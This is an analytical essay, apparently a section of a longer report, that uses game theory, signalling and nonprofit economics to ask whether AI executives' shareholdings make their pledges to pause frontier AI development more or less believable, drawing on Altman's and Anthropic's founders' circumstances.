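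The duty to balance interests allows a pause but does not require one. OpenAI's rules are stricter as written, because its directors must disregard shareholders' financial interests in decisions on safety and security. Delaware law, which governs both companies, gives directors wide discretion over how to balance these interests. A shareholder who sued Anthropic for pausing, or for failing to pause, would probably lose. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the duty, even though the directors are supposed to weigh their interests too.

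## When does giving up money make a promise believable?

Outsiders have few ways to make OpenAI or Anthropic keep a pause pledge, so they have to decide how much to believe it. A listener has good reason to believe a promise if the speaker would gain nothing by lying, if making the promise required a sacrifice that an insincere person would not have made, or if breaking it would now do the speaker more harm than good.

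### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it or punish a lie. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver who acts on the sender's message in a way that affects them both. They found that the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in.

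Suppose the head of an AI company knows how dangerous a new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while a regulator considers every score equally likely. The regulator wants restrictions to match the danger, and the company head wants them 10 points looser. Each cares only about how close the restrictions are to their own target. If the regulator took exact scores at face value, the head would report 50 when the truth was 60, so the regulator would soon stop trusting exact scores.

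A vaguer message can still be believable. If the head says only whether the danger is above or below 70, the regulator sets restrictions at the middle of that range, 35 or 85. A head who knows that the score is exactly 70 wants restrictions of 60, midway between the two responses, and doesn't mind which one he gets. With a lower score he prefers 35 and with a higher score he prefers 85, so he has no reason to lie. If the two sides' targets were only 2 points apart, the head could believably use as many as five ranges. If they were 25 or more points apart, the regulator could learn nothing useful from what he said.

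According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender of a message can reveal everything to the receiver when both want the same outcome, but the receiver learns nothing when their interests are directly opposed. Game theorists call the second case babbling.

A mission claim is harder to believe than a danger score because nearly every leader wants the public to think they would pause, whether or not they would. Any of them can say the mission comes first without giving anything up, so people can't tell from the words alone which leaders would pause.

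However, breaking a public promise usually carries some penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to situations where people can withhold information but can't lie. A pause pledge falls somewhere between, since a leader who broke a clear one would lose some reputation, and a company that misled investors could face lawsuits. These penalties depend on outsiders noticing. A promise to pause after a particular result on a published test is much easier to check than a promise to pause if risks become "unacceptable".

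### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied employers who can't tell in advance which applicants will be good at a job. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but the better workers need half as much money and effort to get each unit of it.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he does better to skip it and take 1. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he gets it. Employers can then tell the two groups apart. If they required only 0.8 units, everyone would get the education and employers would learn nothing from it. The requirement works only if it is between 1 and 2 units.

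Refusing shares can likewise show which founders are devoted to the mission. Suppose giving up a $10 billion stake feels like losing the full $10 billion to a founder who cares mainly about money, but like losing only $2 billion to one devoted to the mission. If a reputation for selflessness is worth $5 billion to each, only the devoted founder refuses. But if both expected the stake to be worth just $1 billion, both would refuse it.

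Refusing shares is a stronger signal when they are already valuable. Altman's original choice to go without OpenAI shares was a weak signal because nobody knew then that they would be worth much. Continuing without them as their value has risen is a stronger signal, but only for periods when he could have had shares by asking. The board's discussions in 2024 suggest he might have been able to.

Spence also noted that a characteristic can be a useful signal for some jobs and useless for others, because how hard it is to acquire may depend on one ability but not another. Refusing shares has the same limitation. A founder who wants power might also feel the loss of $10 billion as if it were only $2 billion, and might value a reputation for selflessness at more than $5 billion, because people give more power to leaders they trust. Refusing shares can show that a founder isn't mainly after money,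 but not whether he wants to protect the public or to run the company.

Employers in Spence's model hire many people, see how well each one works, and revise their beliefs about what education means. The public has had very few chances to watch the head of a leading AI company who owns no shares, and even fewer to see one decide on a costly pause, so its beliefs about what refusing shares means are mostly guesswork.

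### How much a refusal reveals

Section two's example of a founder who turns down his shares assumed that people who want money from the company never do this. A more realistic version lets every kind of founder refuse sometimes. Suppose that an observer starts with these invented beliefs:

| Main motive | Chance before seeing the refusal | Chance that such a founder refuses equity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
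| Mission | 30% | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| Power | 30% | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Money | 40% | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.218 |

By Bayes' rule, the new chance of each motive is its product divided by the total. The chance that the mission drives the founder rises to 0.120 ÷ 0.218, or about 55%. The chance that the motive is power rises to about 41%, and the chance that it is money falls to about 4%.

Refusing shares makes a mission motive more likely almost entirely because it rules out money as the motive. In this example, mission-driven founders refuse shares 20 times as often as money-driven founders, but only a third more often than power-driven ones. An observer who began by thinking mission and power equally likely would still think them nearly equally likely.

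The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows. Each row changes only what it describes.

| Assumption | Mission | Power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| The shares looked nearly worthless, so money-driven founders refuse them 20% of the time | 41% | 31% | 28% |
| Mission-driven founders usually keep shares to give away, and refuse them only 10% of the time | 23% | 70% | 6% |
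| The observer starts at 50% mission and 10% power | 84% | 13% | 3% |

The third row is the biggest problem for Altman's defenders. If people devoted to a cause normally take the money and spend it on the cause, his refusal of shares should lower the observer's estimate that he is devoted below the initial 30%. Anthropic's founders have promised to do roughly what that row describes, although their promise isn't binding.

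By the same method and with the original numbers, seeing a founder keep equity lowers the chance of a mission motive from 30% to about 23%. The drop is small because 60% of mission-driven founders also keep their shares. The observer should therefore be only slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's founders for owning stock.

### Commitment

Unlike a signal, a commitment removes some of the leader's freedom to break the promise later, so it can work even on a leader with bad motives. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the essence of this tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

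His main example is a man bargaining over a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer wants to convince the seller that he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he won't pay more is now true, and the seller can see that.

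Schelling then found a flaw in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, and the third party may well agree, since he would otherwise get nothing. A leader's promise is therefore weak if the people who could release the leader from it are likely to agree. OpenAI removed its profit caps within two years of Altman describing them to the Senate as binding, once it had agreed terms with the state officials who could have challenged the removal.

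Reputation can serve as a commitment too, but Schelling noted that it works only if the public can see both the promise and the outcome. He also described how people escape a commitment by reinterpreting it. If it is unclear what counts as keeping a promise, a leader can break it and deny having done so. A pledge to pause when a model is "too dangerous" is easy to reinterpret, since the company usually decides what "too dangerous" means.

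Binding promises can also do harm. Schelling's negotiators can commit themselves to positions that the other side can't accept, and then both lose. An AI company that bound itself to stop after a certain test result might have to stop because the test was badly designed. Companies therefore have a fair reason to keep some discretion, but doing so gives outsiders less reason to rely on the pledge.

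### Why people trust nonprofits

Nonprofits are the best-known example of people giving up money to earn trust. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* names the contract failure theory of Henry Hansmann, an American legal scholar, as the leading economic explanation of why businesses organize as nonprofits. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but can't distribute it to the people who control the organization.

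Hansmann argued that this ban helps where customers or donors can't easily check what they are paying for. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the examples of famine relief in a foreign country and nursing care. A donor can't watch the food arrive, so the owner of a for-profit relief company could deliver less of it and keep the difference. The head of a nonprofit has less to gain by doing so.

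Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this idea into a model of a founder who may be completely selfish. The founder sells something at an agreed price and then chooses its quality, which no court can verify. Poor quality saves money but troubles the founder's conscience or harms his reputation. In a for-profit firm, the founder takes the surplus as cash. In a nonprofit, he can enjoy it only as perks, such as a nicer office or shorter hours, which are worth less to him, so he gains less by cutting quality.

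In the model's notation, c′(q) is the cost of one more unit of quality, b is what the founder loses in conscience or reputation when quality is one unit lower, and d is the value to him of a dollar's worth of perks, which is less than a dollar. He chooses quality so that:

for-profit: c′(q) = b

nonprofit: d × c′(q) = b

In an invented example, a nursery school can offer any quality up to 5. Providing quality q costs q²/2, so one more unit costs about q. The founder loses 2 for every unit by which quality falls short, and he values perks half as much as cash. Parents correctly predict what he will do. They would pay 26 for the best quality and 5 less for each unit below that.

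| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality chosen | 2 | 4 |
| Price parents pay | 11 | 21 |
| Cost | 2 | 8 |
| Surplus | 9 | 13 |
| Value of the surplus to the founder | 9 | 6.5 |
| Loss of conscience or reputation | 6 | 2 |
| Founder's net gain | 3 | 4.5 |

Even a selfish founder does better here by choosing nonprofit status, because parents pay so much more for a school they trust. But if parents would pay 10 more whatever the quality, the for-profit founder's net gain would rise to 13 and the nonprofit founder's to only 9.5, so the selfish founder would prefer to run a for-profit and keep the cash. Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit.

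OpenAI's move from a nonprofit to capped and then unlimited profits fits that prediction. But OpenAI also needed capital, which the model leaves out, so the move doesn't show that its founders wanted the money for themselves. Glaeser and Shleifer also warned that nonprofit status is a valuable commitment only if the founder can't later convert the firm and pocket the profits. The Foundation kept control and a large stake when OpenAI restructured, which prevented the worst form of such a conversion.

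The model depends on perks being a poor substitute for cash. For someone who wants influence over an important technology, running OpenAI may be worth as much as owning part of it. Then d would be close to 1, and giving up profits would hardly change how the founder behaves. As a partial remedy, Glaeser and Shleifer suggested a governing board of people who can't enjoy the perks or don't want them.

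Other scholars doubt that the nonprofit form earns trust at all. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that Hansmann's theory can explain nonprofits that serve donors, but misdescribes those that serve their own customers. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) objects more broadly that the head of a nonprofit also gains by cheating, because poor work saves effort as well as money. It also calls the form a bad signal, because an inefficient, untrustworthy provider would have made little profit anyway and so gives up less than an honest one by adopting it.

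This second objection applies differently to pauses, because laziness might lead a nursing home's managers to do worse work but would hardly lead an AI company's managers to train a larger model. An AI company is more likely to skip safety work that slows a release, and its leader might do that as readily for prestige as for profit.

Altman's lack of shares resembles a ban on distributing profits that applies only to him. A real nonprofit's ban covers everyone who controls the organisation, and the law enforces it. Altman's colleagues and investors can still grow rich from OpenAI, and he could still accept shares. A 2025 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs listed both Anthropic and OpenAI ("for now") among nonprofit enterprises, though Anthropic is legally a for-profit company. The post was about businesses that thrive without ordinary shareholder control, not about whether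 their leaders can get rich.

### A rule for deciding to pause

These ideas can be combined in a simple rule. A leader who has the power to pause does so if:

B > sL + X + C

B is the value the leader puts on avoiding the harm that the pause would prevent. It can be thought of as the most money he or she would personally give up to prevent that harm. s is the leader's share of the company, and L is the fall in the company's value. X is the loss on the leader's outside holdings, and C covers non-financial losses, such as power or the respect of colleagues.

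Suppose a pause removes $170 billion of value, which is about a fifth of OpenAI's valuation in spring 2026 or about an eighth of Anthropic's at its offer price. The table shows sL for a leader with no shares, with the 1.4% that each Anthropic founder owns, and with the 7% that Bloomberg reported OpenAI had considered for Altman. The last column assumes that X is $0.4 billion and C is worth $1 billion to the leader.

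| Share of the company (s) | Loss on shares (sL) | B needed for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | More than $1.4 billion |
| 1.4% | $2.38 billion | More than $3.78 billion |
| 7% | $11.9 billion | More than $13.3 billion |

Equity changes the decision only for some leaders. A leader who values avoiding the harm at $20 billion pauses in all three cases, and one who values it at $500 million pauses in none. A leader who values it at $3 billion pauses if he owns no shares but carries on if he owns 1.4%. How much giving up equity raises the chance of a pause therefore depends on how many leaders fall in this middle group, which nobody knows.

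The rule assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone, which is wrong for billionaires. Someone with $20 billion may not care much about losing $2.38 billion, so the table probably overstates how strongly a stake discourages a pause. The rule also assumes that B is fixed, but a large stake raises sL and can also lower B by biasing a leader's view of the danger.

Shares also give a leader a reason to avoid accidents that would ruin the company. If D is the average loss of company value that the pause would prevent, the rule becomes:

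B > s(L − D) + X + C

B now covers only what the leader cares about apart from his own shares. Suppose the company is worth $1.4 trillion and the pause removes a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out its entire value. D is then $70 billion, and a leader with a 1.4% stake would expect to lose $1.4 billion on his shares by pausing, rather than $2.38 billion. If the pause removed more than about a 12% chance of ruin, his shares would give him a reason to pause.

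### When a leader with shares is more believable

Having a lot to lose can also make a leader's words more convincing. If someone with $20 billion of stock says the industry should slow down, he is saying something that could reduce his own fortune. American courts use the same reasoning when they accept certain second-hand statements that hurt the person who made them, because people rarely say such things unless they believe them. A leader without equity risks less money by calling for a pause, so the call is weaker evidence of what he thinks.

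Bayes' rule shows how much a leader's shareholding could affect the credibility of a call for a pause. Suppose half of all leaders sincerely want a pause, and half of those publicly call for one. An insincere leader with no shares might make the same call 20% of the time to look responsible, but one with a large stake might do so only 5% of the time. After hearing the call, an observer should think it 71% likely that the leader without shares is sincere, and 91% likely that the leader with a large stake is.

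A founder's call for a pause makes his promises more believable only if it is expensive for him. If he announces that his own company will stop tomorrow, he may lose billions. If he says that everyone should stop together, he may lose very little, because investors may not expect it to happen. He could even gain from an industry-wide pause, which could preserve his company's lead if it is ahead and stop rivals from getting further away if it is behind. Anthropic's preference for the whole industry to pause together is therefore weaker evidence that its founders would act against their financial interests than a decision to pause alone would be.

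A pause would also cost the shareholder more money. Suppose that sincere leaders without shares follow through 80% of the time and sincere shareholders 60%, while insincere leaders never do. The chance of a pause after the call is then about 57% for the leader without shares (71% × 80%) and 55% for the shareholder (91% × 60%). With these invented numbers, the shareholder is much more likely to be sincere but slightly less likely to pause.

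### The case for giving managers shares

A well-known theory supports the investors who pushed for Altman to own part of OpenAI. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) explains why managers who own little of a company may run it badly. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the firm's money on his own enjoyment loses the whole dollar. If he has sold 5% of the shares, he loses only 95 cents, so he will spend a little more. A manager with no shares loses nothing. Economists call the resulting waste, and the cost of trying to prevent it, agency costs.

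Jensen and Meckling's examples of such spending included buying supplies from friends and having "a larger than optimal computer to play with". They thought reduced effort was probably a bigger problem, since a manager with a small stake has less reason to work hard at finding profitable new projects.

Suppose an AI company spends $10 billion on a data centre it turns out not to need. A chief executive with 7% of the company loses $700 million, one with 1.4% loses $140 million, and one with no shares loses nothing. Losses from a reckless product launch that brings lawsuits and drives away customers would also depend on the executive's stake. By this argument, a leader without equity bears too little of the damage from bad decisions, including unsafe ones.

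Shares in OpenAI would not have solved Altman's conflict over Helion, however, because a large outside holding can easily outweigh a stake in the company. If he had owned 7% of OpenAI and it had lost the entire $500 million he reportedly wanted it to invest, his share of the loss would have been $35 million. The deal would have raised the paper value of his Helion stake by more than $9 billion.

Shares are only one way to control a manager. Ma (2025) traces how economists looked to other remedies, including takeovers, laws against self-dealing, and debt that leaves managers less money to waste. Demsetz and Villalonga (2001) argued that there should be no systematic link between who owns a company and how well it performs, because owners choose arrangements that suit their business. A company whose managers hold few shares may therefore have other ways to control them.

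Jensen and Meckling's own theory contains a stronger reply. They also studied how shareholders can gain by taking risks at lenders' expense, as Stulz (2025) recounts in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*. If a company with $100 in assets and $90 in debts does nothing, its shareholders are left with $10. If it makes a bet that is equally likely to leave it with $150 or $30, shareholders end up with either $60 or nothing, an average of $30. The bet reduces the average value of the company's assets from $100 to $90, but lenders bear the loss.

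When an AI company takes a risk, the public is in a similar position to those lenders, except that it never agreed to bear the risk and can't charge interest for it. The agency-cost argument is therefore convincing about wasted data centres, but much less convincing about pauses meant to prevent harm outside the company.

Stulz notes that Jensen later studied overvalued equity as a source of agency costs too. When investors expect more than a business can deliver, managers who own its shares may take bad risks to keep the price up. A pause would be especially unwelcome at such a company because it would mean admitting that the business can't meet those expectations.

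### Comparing ways to make a pledge stronger

A leader who wants to make a pause pledge more believable has several options. They change different parts of the rule, and some are much easier to reverse than others.

| Device | What it changes | How easily the leader could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgoing shares | Sets s to zero for now | Easily, by accepting a later grant |
| Binding ban on later grants | Keeps s at zero | With difficulty, if an independent outsider must agree |
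| Irrevocable gift of shares | Lowers s | Not at all, though new grants could replace the shares |
| Blind trust | Lowers X only as the trustee sells | Fairly easily, unless the terms forbid it |
| Selling outside holdings | Sets X to zero | Easily for listed shares, which the leader could buy again |
| Handing over the decision | Replaces the leader's B, s, X and C with other people's | Depends on who can replace those people or change the rules |

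A ban on later share grants would be an improvement, and it would require little sacrifice from a leader who already says he doesn't want shares. To avoid the flaw in Schelling's bet, the power to lift the ban would have to belong to someone with no reason to please the leader or the investors. The ban would also have to cover bonuses tied to the company's valuation, which could give him the same interest as shares would.

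An irrevocable gift would do more for the credibility of a founder with a large stake. If an Anthropic founder gave away 80% of a 1.4% holding, his stake would fall to 0.28% and his loss in the $170 billion example would fall from $2.38 billion to $476 million. He might still care about the charity's losses, so some of the pressure against pausing would remain. That pressure would be weaker if the charity sold the shares immediately, because a later pause could not reduce the proceeds.

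A blind trust is the weakest of the six for someone whose wealth is mostly in one private company, because he would know the trust probably still held his stake. Selling the stake himself would be better, provided he gave up the gain and had no private agreement to buy it back.

Only handing the decision to someone else also deals with C. A leader with no shares and no outside holdings may still hate to lose status or see a rival win, and selling or giving away assets can't change that. Trustees or committee members from outside the industry may care less about those things, though they have their own reasons to hesitate, such as the prospect of a public fight with a famous chief executive. They also depend on the company to tell them how dangerous a model is. If the leader wants to carry on and they want to be cautious, his reports to them become cheap talk again, unless they can run their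 own tests or question the staff without him.

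## What besides money would a chief executive lose by pausing?

A leader who gives up shares removes one reason to avoid a pause, but he may enjoy running the company for reasons other than money. When asked about his lack of a stake at the Bloomberg technology conference in June 2023, Altman said, "I still get a lot of selfish benefit from this." Robison (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* that he meant having impact, being in the room for interesting conversations, and having an interesting life.

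Economists use the term "private benefits of control" for the power, status, influence and other rewards a person gets from running a company, apart from the money it pays them. One way to estimate these benefits is from what buyers pay for control. If shares trade at $10 and someone pays $12 each for enough of them to run the company, control may be worth about $2 a share to that buyer, though part of the $2 could reflect plans to make the business more profitable. Nobody can price Altman's position this way, because he has no controlling block of shares to sell.

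In the rule for deciding to pause, the loss of these benefits is part of C, the leader's non-financial losses. Refusing shares does not reduce these losses and can make some of them larger.

### Power and the job itself

Altman told Vanity Fair that power "would be closer to true" as a motive. Dina reported that in the same answer he also said he has the most interesting and impactful job in the world and wants to leave a mark. The admission about power is fairly believable because it does him no obvious good, but it is also vague, since a person can want impact to help people or to be the one who decides.

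Paul Graham, Altman's mentor at Y Combinator, gave the New York Times two possible reasons in 2023 why Altman would work on something that wouldn't make him richer: he probably had enough money, and "he likes power". Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people for their New Yorker investigation, and most described Altman as having an unrelenting drive for more power, according to Mother Jones (2026), whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

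A chief executive who pauses his company's most important project loses power if rivals overtake the company, or if angry directors, investors and staff force him out. The pause itself does not take power away from him, because ordering it is a use of power and he also decides when work resumes.

Holding no shares makes the second danger worse. If Anthropic's board dismissed Amodei, he would still own about $20 billion of its stock at the offer price. Altman would leave OpenAI with no direct stake and no shareholder votes, so nearly all his influence there depends on keeping his job. Describing his 2023 dismissal in court, he said, "I had poured the last years of my life into this," and that he was watching it "about to be destroyed" (Quartz, 2026). But Microsoft hired him within days, so losing OpenAI would not have meant losing all influence over AI.

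### What Altman's co-founders asked him in 2017

Altman wanted to be OpenAI's chief executive before it had any shares for him to refuse. In 2017 he, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise money for computing power. Musk wanted a majority of the equity, initial control and the post of chief executive. Fortune (2026) noted that Altman wanted the post too.

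On 20 September 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts" on behalf of himself and Brockman. OpenAI (2024) published it in full while fighting Musk's lawsuit. The two men told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but they feared he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary".

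They then told Altman, "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," and added that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also said they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve and what he would give up for it.

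Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", which did not answer the questions about his motives. He answered one of them in court in May 2026, when Musk's lawyer Molo, who said Altman had been "fixated" in 2017 on becoming chief executive, asked what the political goals were. Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California, according to The Mendocino Voice.

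The email is strong evidence that two close colleagues were uneasy about Altman's motives, since they told him so directly and in private, but it doesn't show that their suspicions were right. They also praised him for resisting Musk over who would control AGI in the long term. Altman testified that Musk's demand for complete control had made him "extremely uncomfortable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Preventing one man from controlling AGI is a public-spirited reason to want the top job, although a rival for the job might give the same reason.

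Sutskever and Brockman also criticised themselves for not challenging Musk over control. They admitted that they had held back because they were thinking about financial returns two or three years away: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" The prospect of owning shares had distracted them from the question they considered most important. Altman may have seen that question more clearly, but he was also competing for the job.

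Their worry about Musk applies to any leader who promises to pause. A leader can mean the promise now and feel differently once the company is close to AGI. Altman described a similar danger in an April 2026 blog post, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quoted his comparison of AGI to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts people who want to control it. Altman wrote that AGI "makes people do crazy things". His solution was to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring", according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

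If he is right, the public should want outside limits on people like him. He proposed one in November 2015, when he told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. But OpenAI later lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for leading AI companies, as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* pointed out. (The column's author has a fiancé who works at Anthropic.)

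### Status and the reward for looking unselfish

A leader who pauses could also lose his place in history, because a rival might use the time to build AGI first. Status also brings more immediate rewards. On the day Altman talked about selfish benefits, Bloomberg had to rearrange its conference so that he could reach a White House dinner with India's prime minister. Heads of AI companies that have fallen behind probably get fewer such invitations. Holding no shares does not reduce this loss, and it may make status matter more to Altman because he gets so little else from OpenAI.

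Refusing shares can be a source of status in its own right. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, modelled people who do good partly because they care about the cause, partly for any payment, and partly for the sake of their image. In simplified form:

net benefit = satisfaction + payment + image − cost

image = visibility × (value of seeming generous − harm from seeming greedy)

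Observers can't see a person's motives, so they infer them from what the person does and what he is paid for it. A payment can therefore backfire, as when some people who would give blood for free may stay away if a clinic offers cash, because others could no longer tell they were being generous.

Suppose a founder values his shares at $2 billion. Refusing them gives him satisfaction worth $0.5 billion to him, and if everyone hears about it, his better image is worth another $1.8 billion. Refusing in public leaves him $0.3 billion better off, while refusing in secret would leave him $1.5 billion worse off, so he refuses only if people will know. He still makes a financial sacrifice, but he gets something he values more in return.

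OpenAI's founders thought that looking unselfish was useful. According to notes OpenAI published from a September 2017 call, Musk said it was "absolutely vital" that they not lose the "moral high ground" while moving away from a pure nonprofit. The following January, Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" in an email to Musk. He recommended trying to remain a nonprofit and giving governments advice they could trust, since he had heard that they mistrusted advice from companies. Altman's statement to the Senate that he had no equity could have earned him that kind of trust, whether or not that was why he refused the shares.

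The reward is smaller if the audience suspects a founder of wanting power, which may be why Altman came to regret forgoing his shares.

Anthropic's founders can earn the same kind of reward from their giving pledge while giving up less money at first, because they received public credit before they had given away most of the shares.

The wish to look unselfish can also make some pauses more likely. A leader who cares about his image has a good reason to publicly halt a famous model, but much less reason to cancel a dangerous project that nobody outside the company knows about.

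### Loyalty to staff

A pause would hurt people who have worked for the chief executive for years. OpenAI's stock-based pay averages $1.5 million per worker, the highest of any technology start-up in history, according to a February 2026 headline in Fortune. A 10% fall in the share price would cut an award of that size by $150,000. Researchers would also have to put aside work they care about while competitors continued with theirs.

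Altman has reasons to feel loyal to his staff, who helped him get his job back in 2023. He told the court that he had "really wanted to stand up for Greg and Ilya" when Musk proposed how to divide the equity in 2017. Bloomberg Government reported that he also testified to donating $3.75 million to the early nonprofit and giving employees equity interests he held worth "a multiple of that". If he gave away that much to help them, he would probably dislike shrinking their savings by pausing.

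A chief executive who holds no shares could find it harder to ask staff to accept a pause, even though their losses would be the same either way. A founder with a large stake can tell employees that he is losing more than any of them. Altman would be asking them to accept a loss on OpenAI shares that he would hardly bear himself. He could reduce their losses by paying more in cash during a pause, if the company could afford it. Some employees might welcome a pause out of concern for safety, so loyalty to staff is not always a reason to carry on.

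### The belief that a rival would be worse

Many leaders of AI companies argue that stopping would let someone less careful get ahead. Altman expressed a version of this view in a May 2015 email to Musk, before OpenAI existed. The email, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, said that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI from being developed. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman wanted "someone other than Google to do it first."

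Anthropic makes a similar argument. It has called its work a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. It has also argued that researchers need access to the most capable models to study their dangers. In a January 2026 essay on AI's risks, Amodei wrote that "Humanity needs to wake up", but argued that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was unworkable because other companies and authoritarian countries would continue.

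This belief is hard to separate from self-interest. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which the programmer Willison quoted on his blog, Altman proposed releasing a small language model that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before the start-up Stability "or someone else does". He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Having fewer powerful models in circulation might make the world safer, but OpenAI would certainly benefit if fewer competitors were funded.

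The two companies also distrust each other. Platformer reported that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in April 2026 that Anthropic relied on frightening people and believed that "a small group of elites should control AI". If each company thinks the other is more dangerous, both will feel justified in racing, even though at least one of them is wrong.

A leader without shares has less financial reason to persuade himself that his company is the safest, so giving them up should weaken this belief slightly. But pride could still bias him toward it. He might also trust his own judgement too much because he knows that money isn't affecting it.

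### Does sincere belief make a pause less likely?

Devotion to the mission could make a pause less likely. A chief executive who cares only about money might pause if the government paid him enough, but one who sincerely thinks his company is humanity's best hope might refuse any amount.

The opposite argument is that nobody would accept what they would lose by stopping without such a belief. Brockman expressed it in a 2018 email to Musk, writing that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. Altman told Fortune in September 2026 that OpenAI must be willing to pause, slow down or withhold its most powerful systems until it can make a convincing case that they are safe.

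Which argument is right depends on what the leader believes about his rivals. Suppose he thinks the chance of disaster is 5% if his company builds AGI first without pausing, 3% if it pauses and still builds AGI first, and 10% if a rival builds it first. Suppose he also thinks a rival has a 30% chance of being first if his company doesn't pause.

| Decision | Chance that a rival wins | Overall chance of disaster |
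|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 30% | 6.5% |
| Pause alone, and rivals gain a little | 40% | 5.8% |
| Pause alone, and rivals gain a lot | 70% | 7.9% |
| Everyone pauses | 30% | 5.1% or less |

With these invented numbers, a completely unselfish leader would refuse to pause alone if he expected that to raise a rival's chance of winning above 50%, but he would still support a pause by everyone. If he thought a rival's AGI carried the same 5% risk as his own, he would pause alone even if that gave the rival a 70% chance of winning, because the overall risk would fall from 5% to 4.4%.

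The argument for racing also fails if the company's own model looks dangerous enough. Suppose tests persuade the leader that there would be a 20% chance of disaster if his company won. The overall risk of carrying on would then be 17%. Pausing would lower it to 10% at most, even if a rival were certain to win. A sincere leader would stop, provided he did not explain away the test results.

Altman's stated standard is stricter than this reasoning requires. He told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, whatever its rivals are doing. Anyone who still believes what he wrote about Google in 2015 would find that standard hard to keep when a competitor was close behind. Anthropic's preference for slowing down together is much more consistent with Amodei's reasons for building frontier models, but it gives the public little reason to expect Anthropic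 to stop alone.

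## Are executives who hold stock less careful about safety?

The nearest evidence comes from food and drug makers, banks, nursing homes and other businesses, because nobody can compare hundreds of AI companies run by people with and without shares. It suggests stock options make executives somewhat less careful, while ordinary shares have no clear effect. Altman holds neither in OpenAI. About 99% of each Anthropic founder's stake is ordinary shares, so the research on options has little relevance to them.

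### Stock options and product recalls

Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak, management researchers at the University of Notre Dame, used data from 2004 to 2011 to study 386 chief executives of public companies that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. As Gilroy (2015) reported in *Throwing caution to the wind*, they measured the share of each executive's pay that came as stock options over two years, then checked whether the company recalled a product in the following year. Companies that paid a larger share in options were more likely to have a recall and had more of them.

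Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) quotes a finding that raising options from 25% to 75% of a chief executive's pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%. If that is a relative increase, a company with a 20% chance of a recall in a given year would have a 27% chance after the change. That difference matters to customers, but it requires a very large change in pay.

The companies made food, drink and personal care products, or drugs and medical devices. Morgenson (2015) noted in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages* that these two industries accounted for over 85% of the FDA's recalls in the period. The researchers counted recalls of products that could kill or seriously harm people, and of products that could cause only temporary or reversible harm.

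The link between options and recalls was weaker for long-serving chief executives. Gilroy reported that founders were "more or less immune" to the effect, though a summary by North Carolina State University describes it only as weaker for them. The researchers suggested that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. Another possible reason, according to Morgenson, is that founders usually own a lot of shares and so have more to lose.

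If founders are careful because they are attached to what they built, Altman can be expected to be careful too. If they are careful because they own shares, he lacks that reason to be careful. Anthropic's founders can be expected to be careful under either explanation.

The study shows a correlation, and options may not be the cause. Boards that want a bold strategy may grant more options and also approve more new products, some of which would fail however the chief executive was paid. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of carelessness, because the study counts a cautious company that quickly withdraws a suspect product as having a safety problem but misses one that hides the fault. *Mixed Gambles in Product Recalls* (2025) links chief executives' options to the tactics companies use to manage their image during a recall.

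### How options differ from shares

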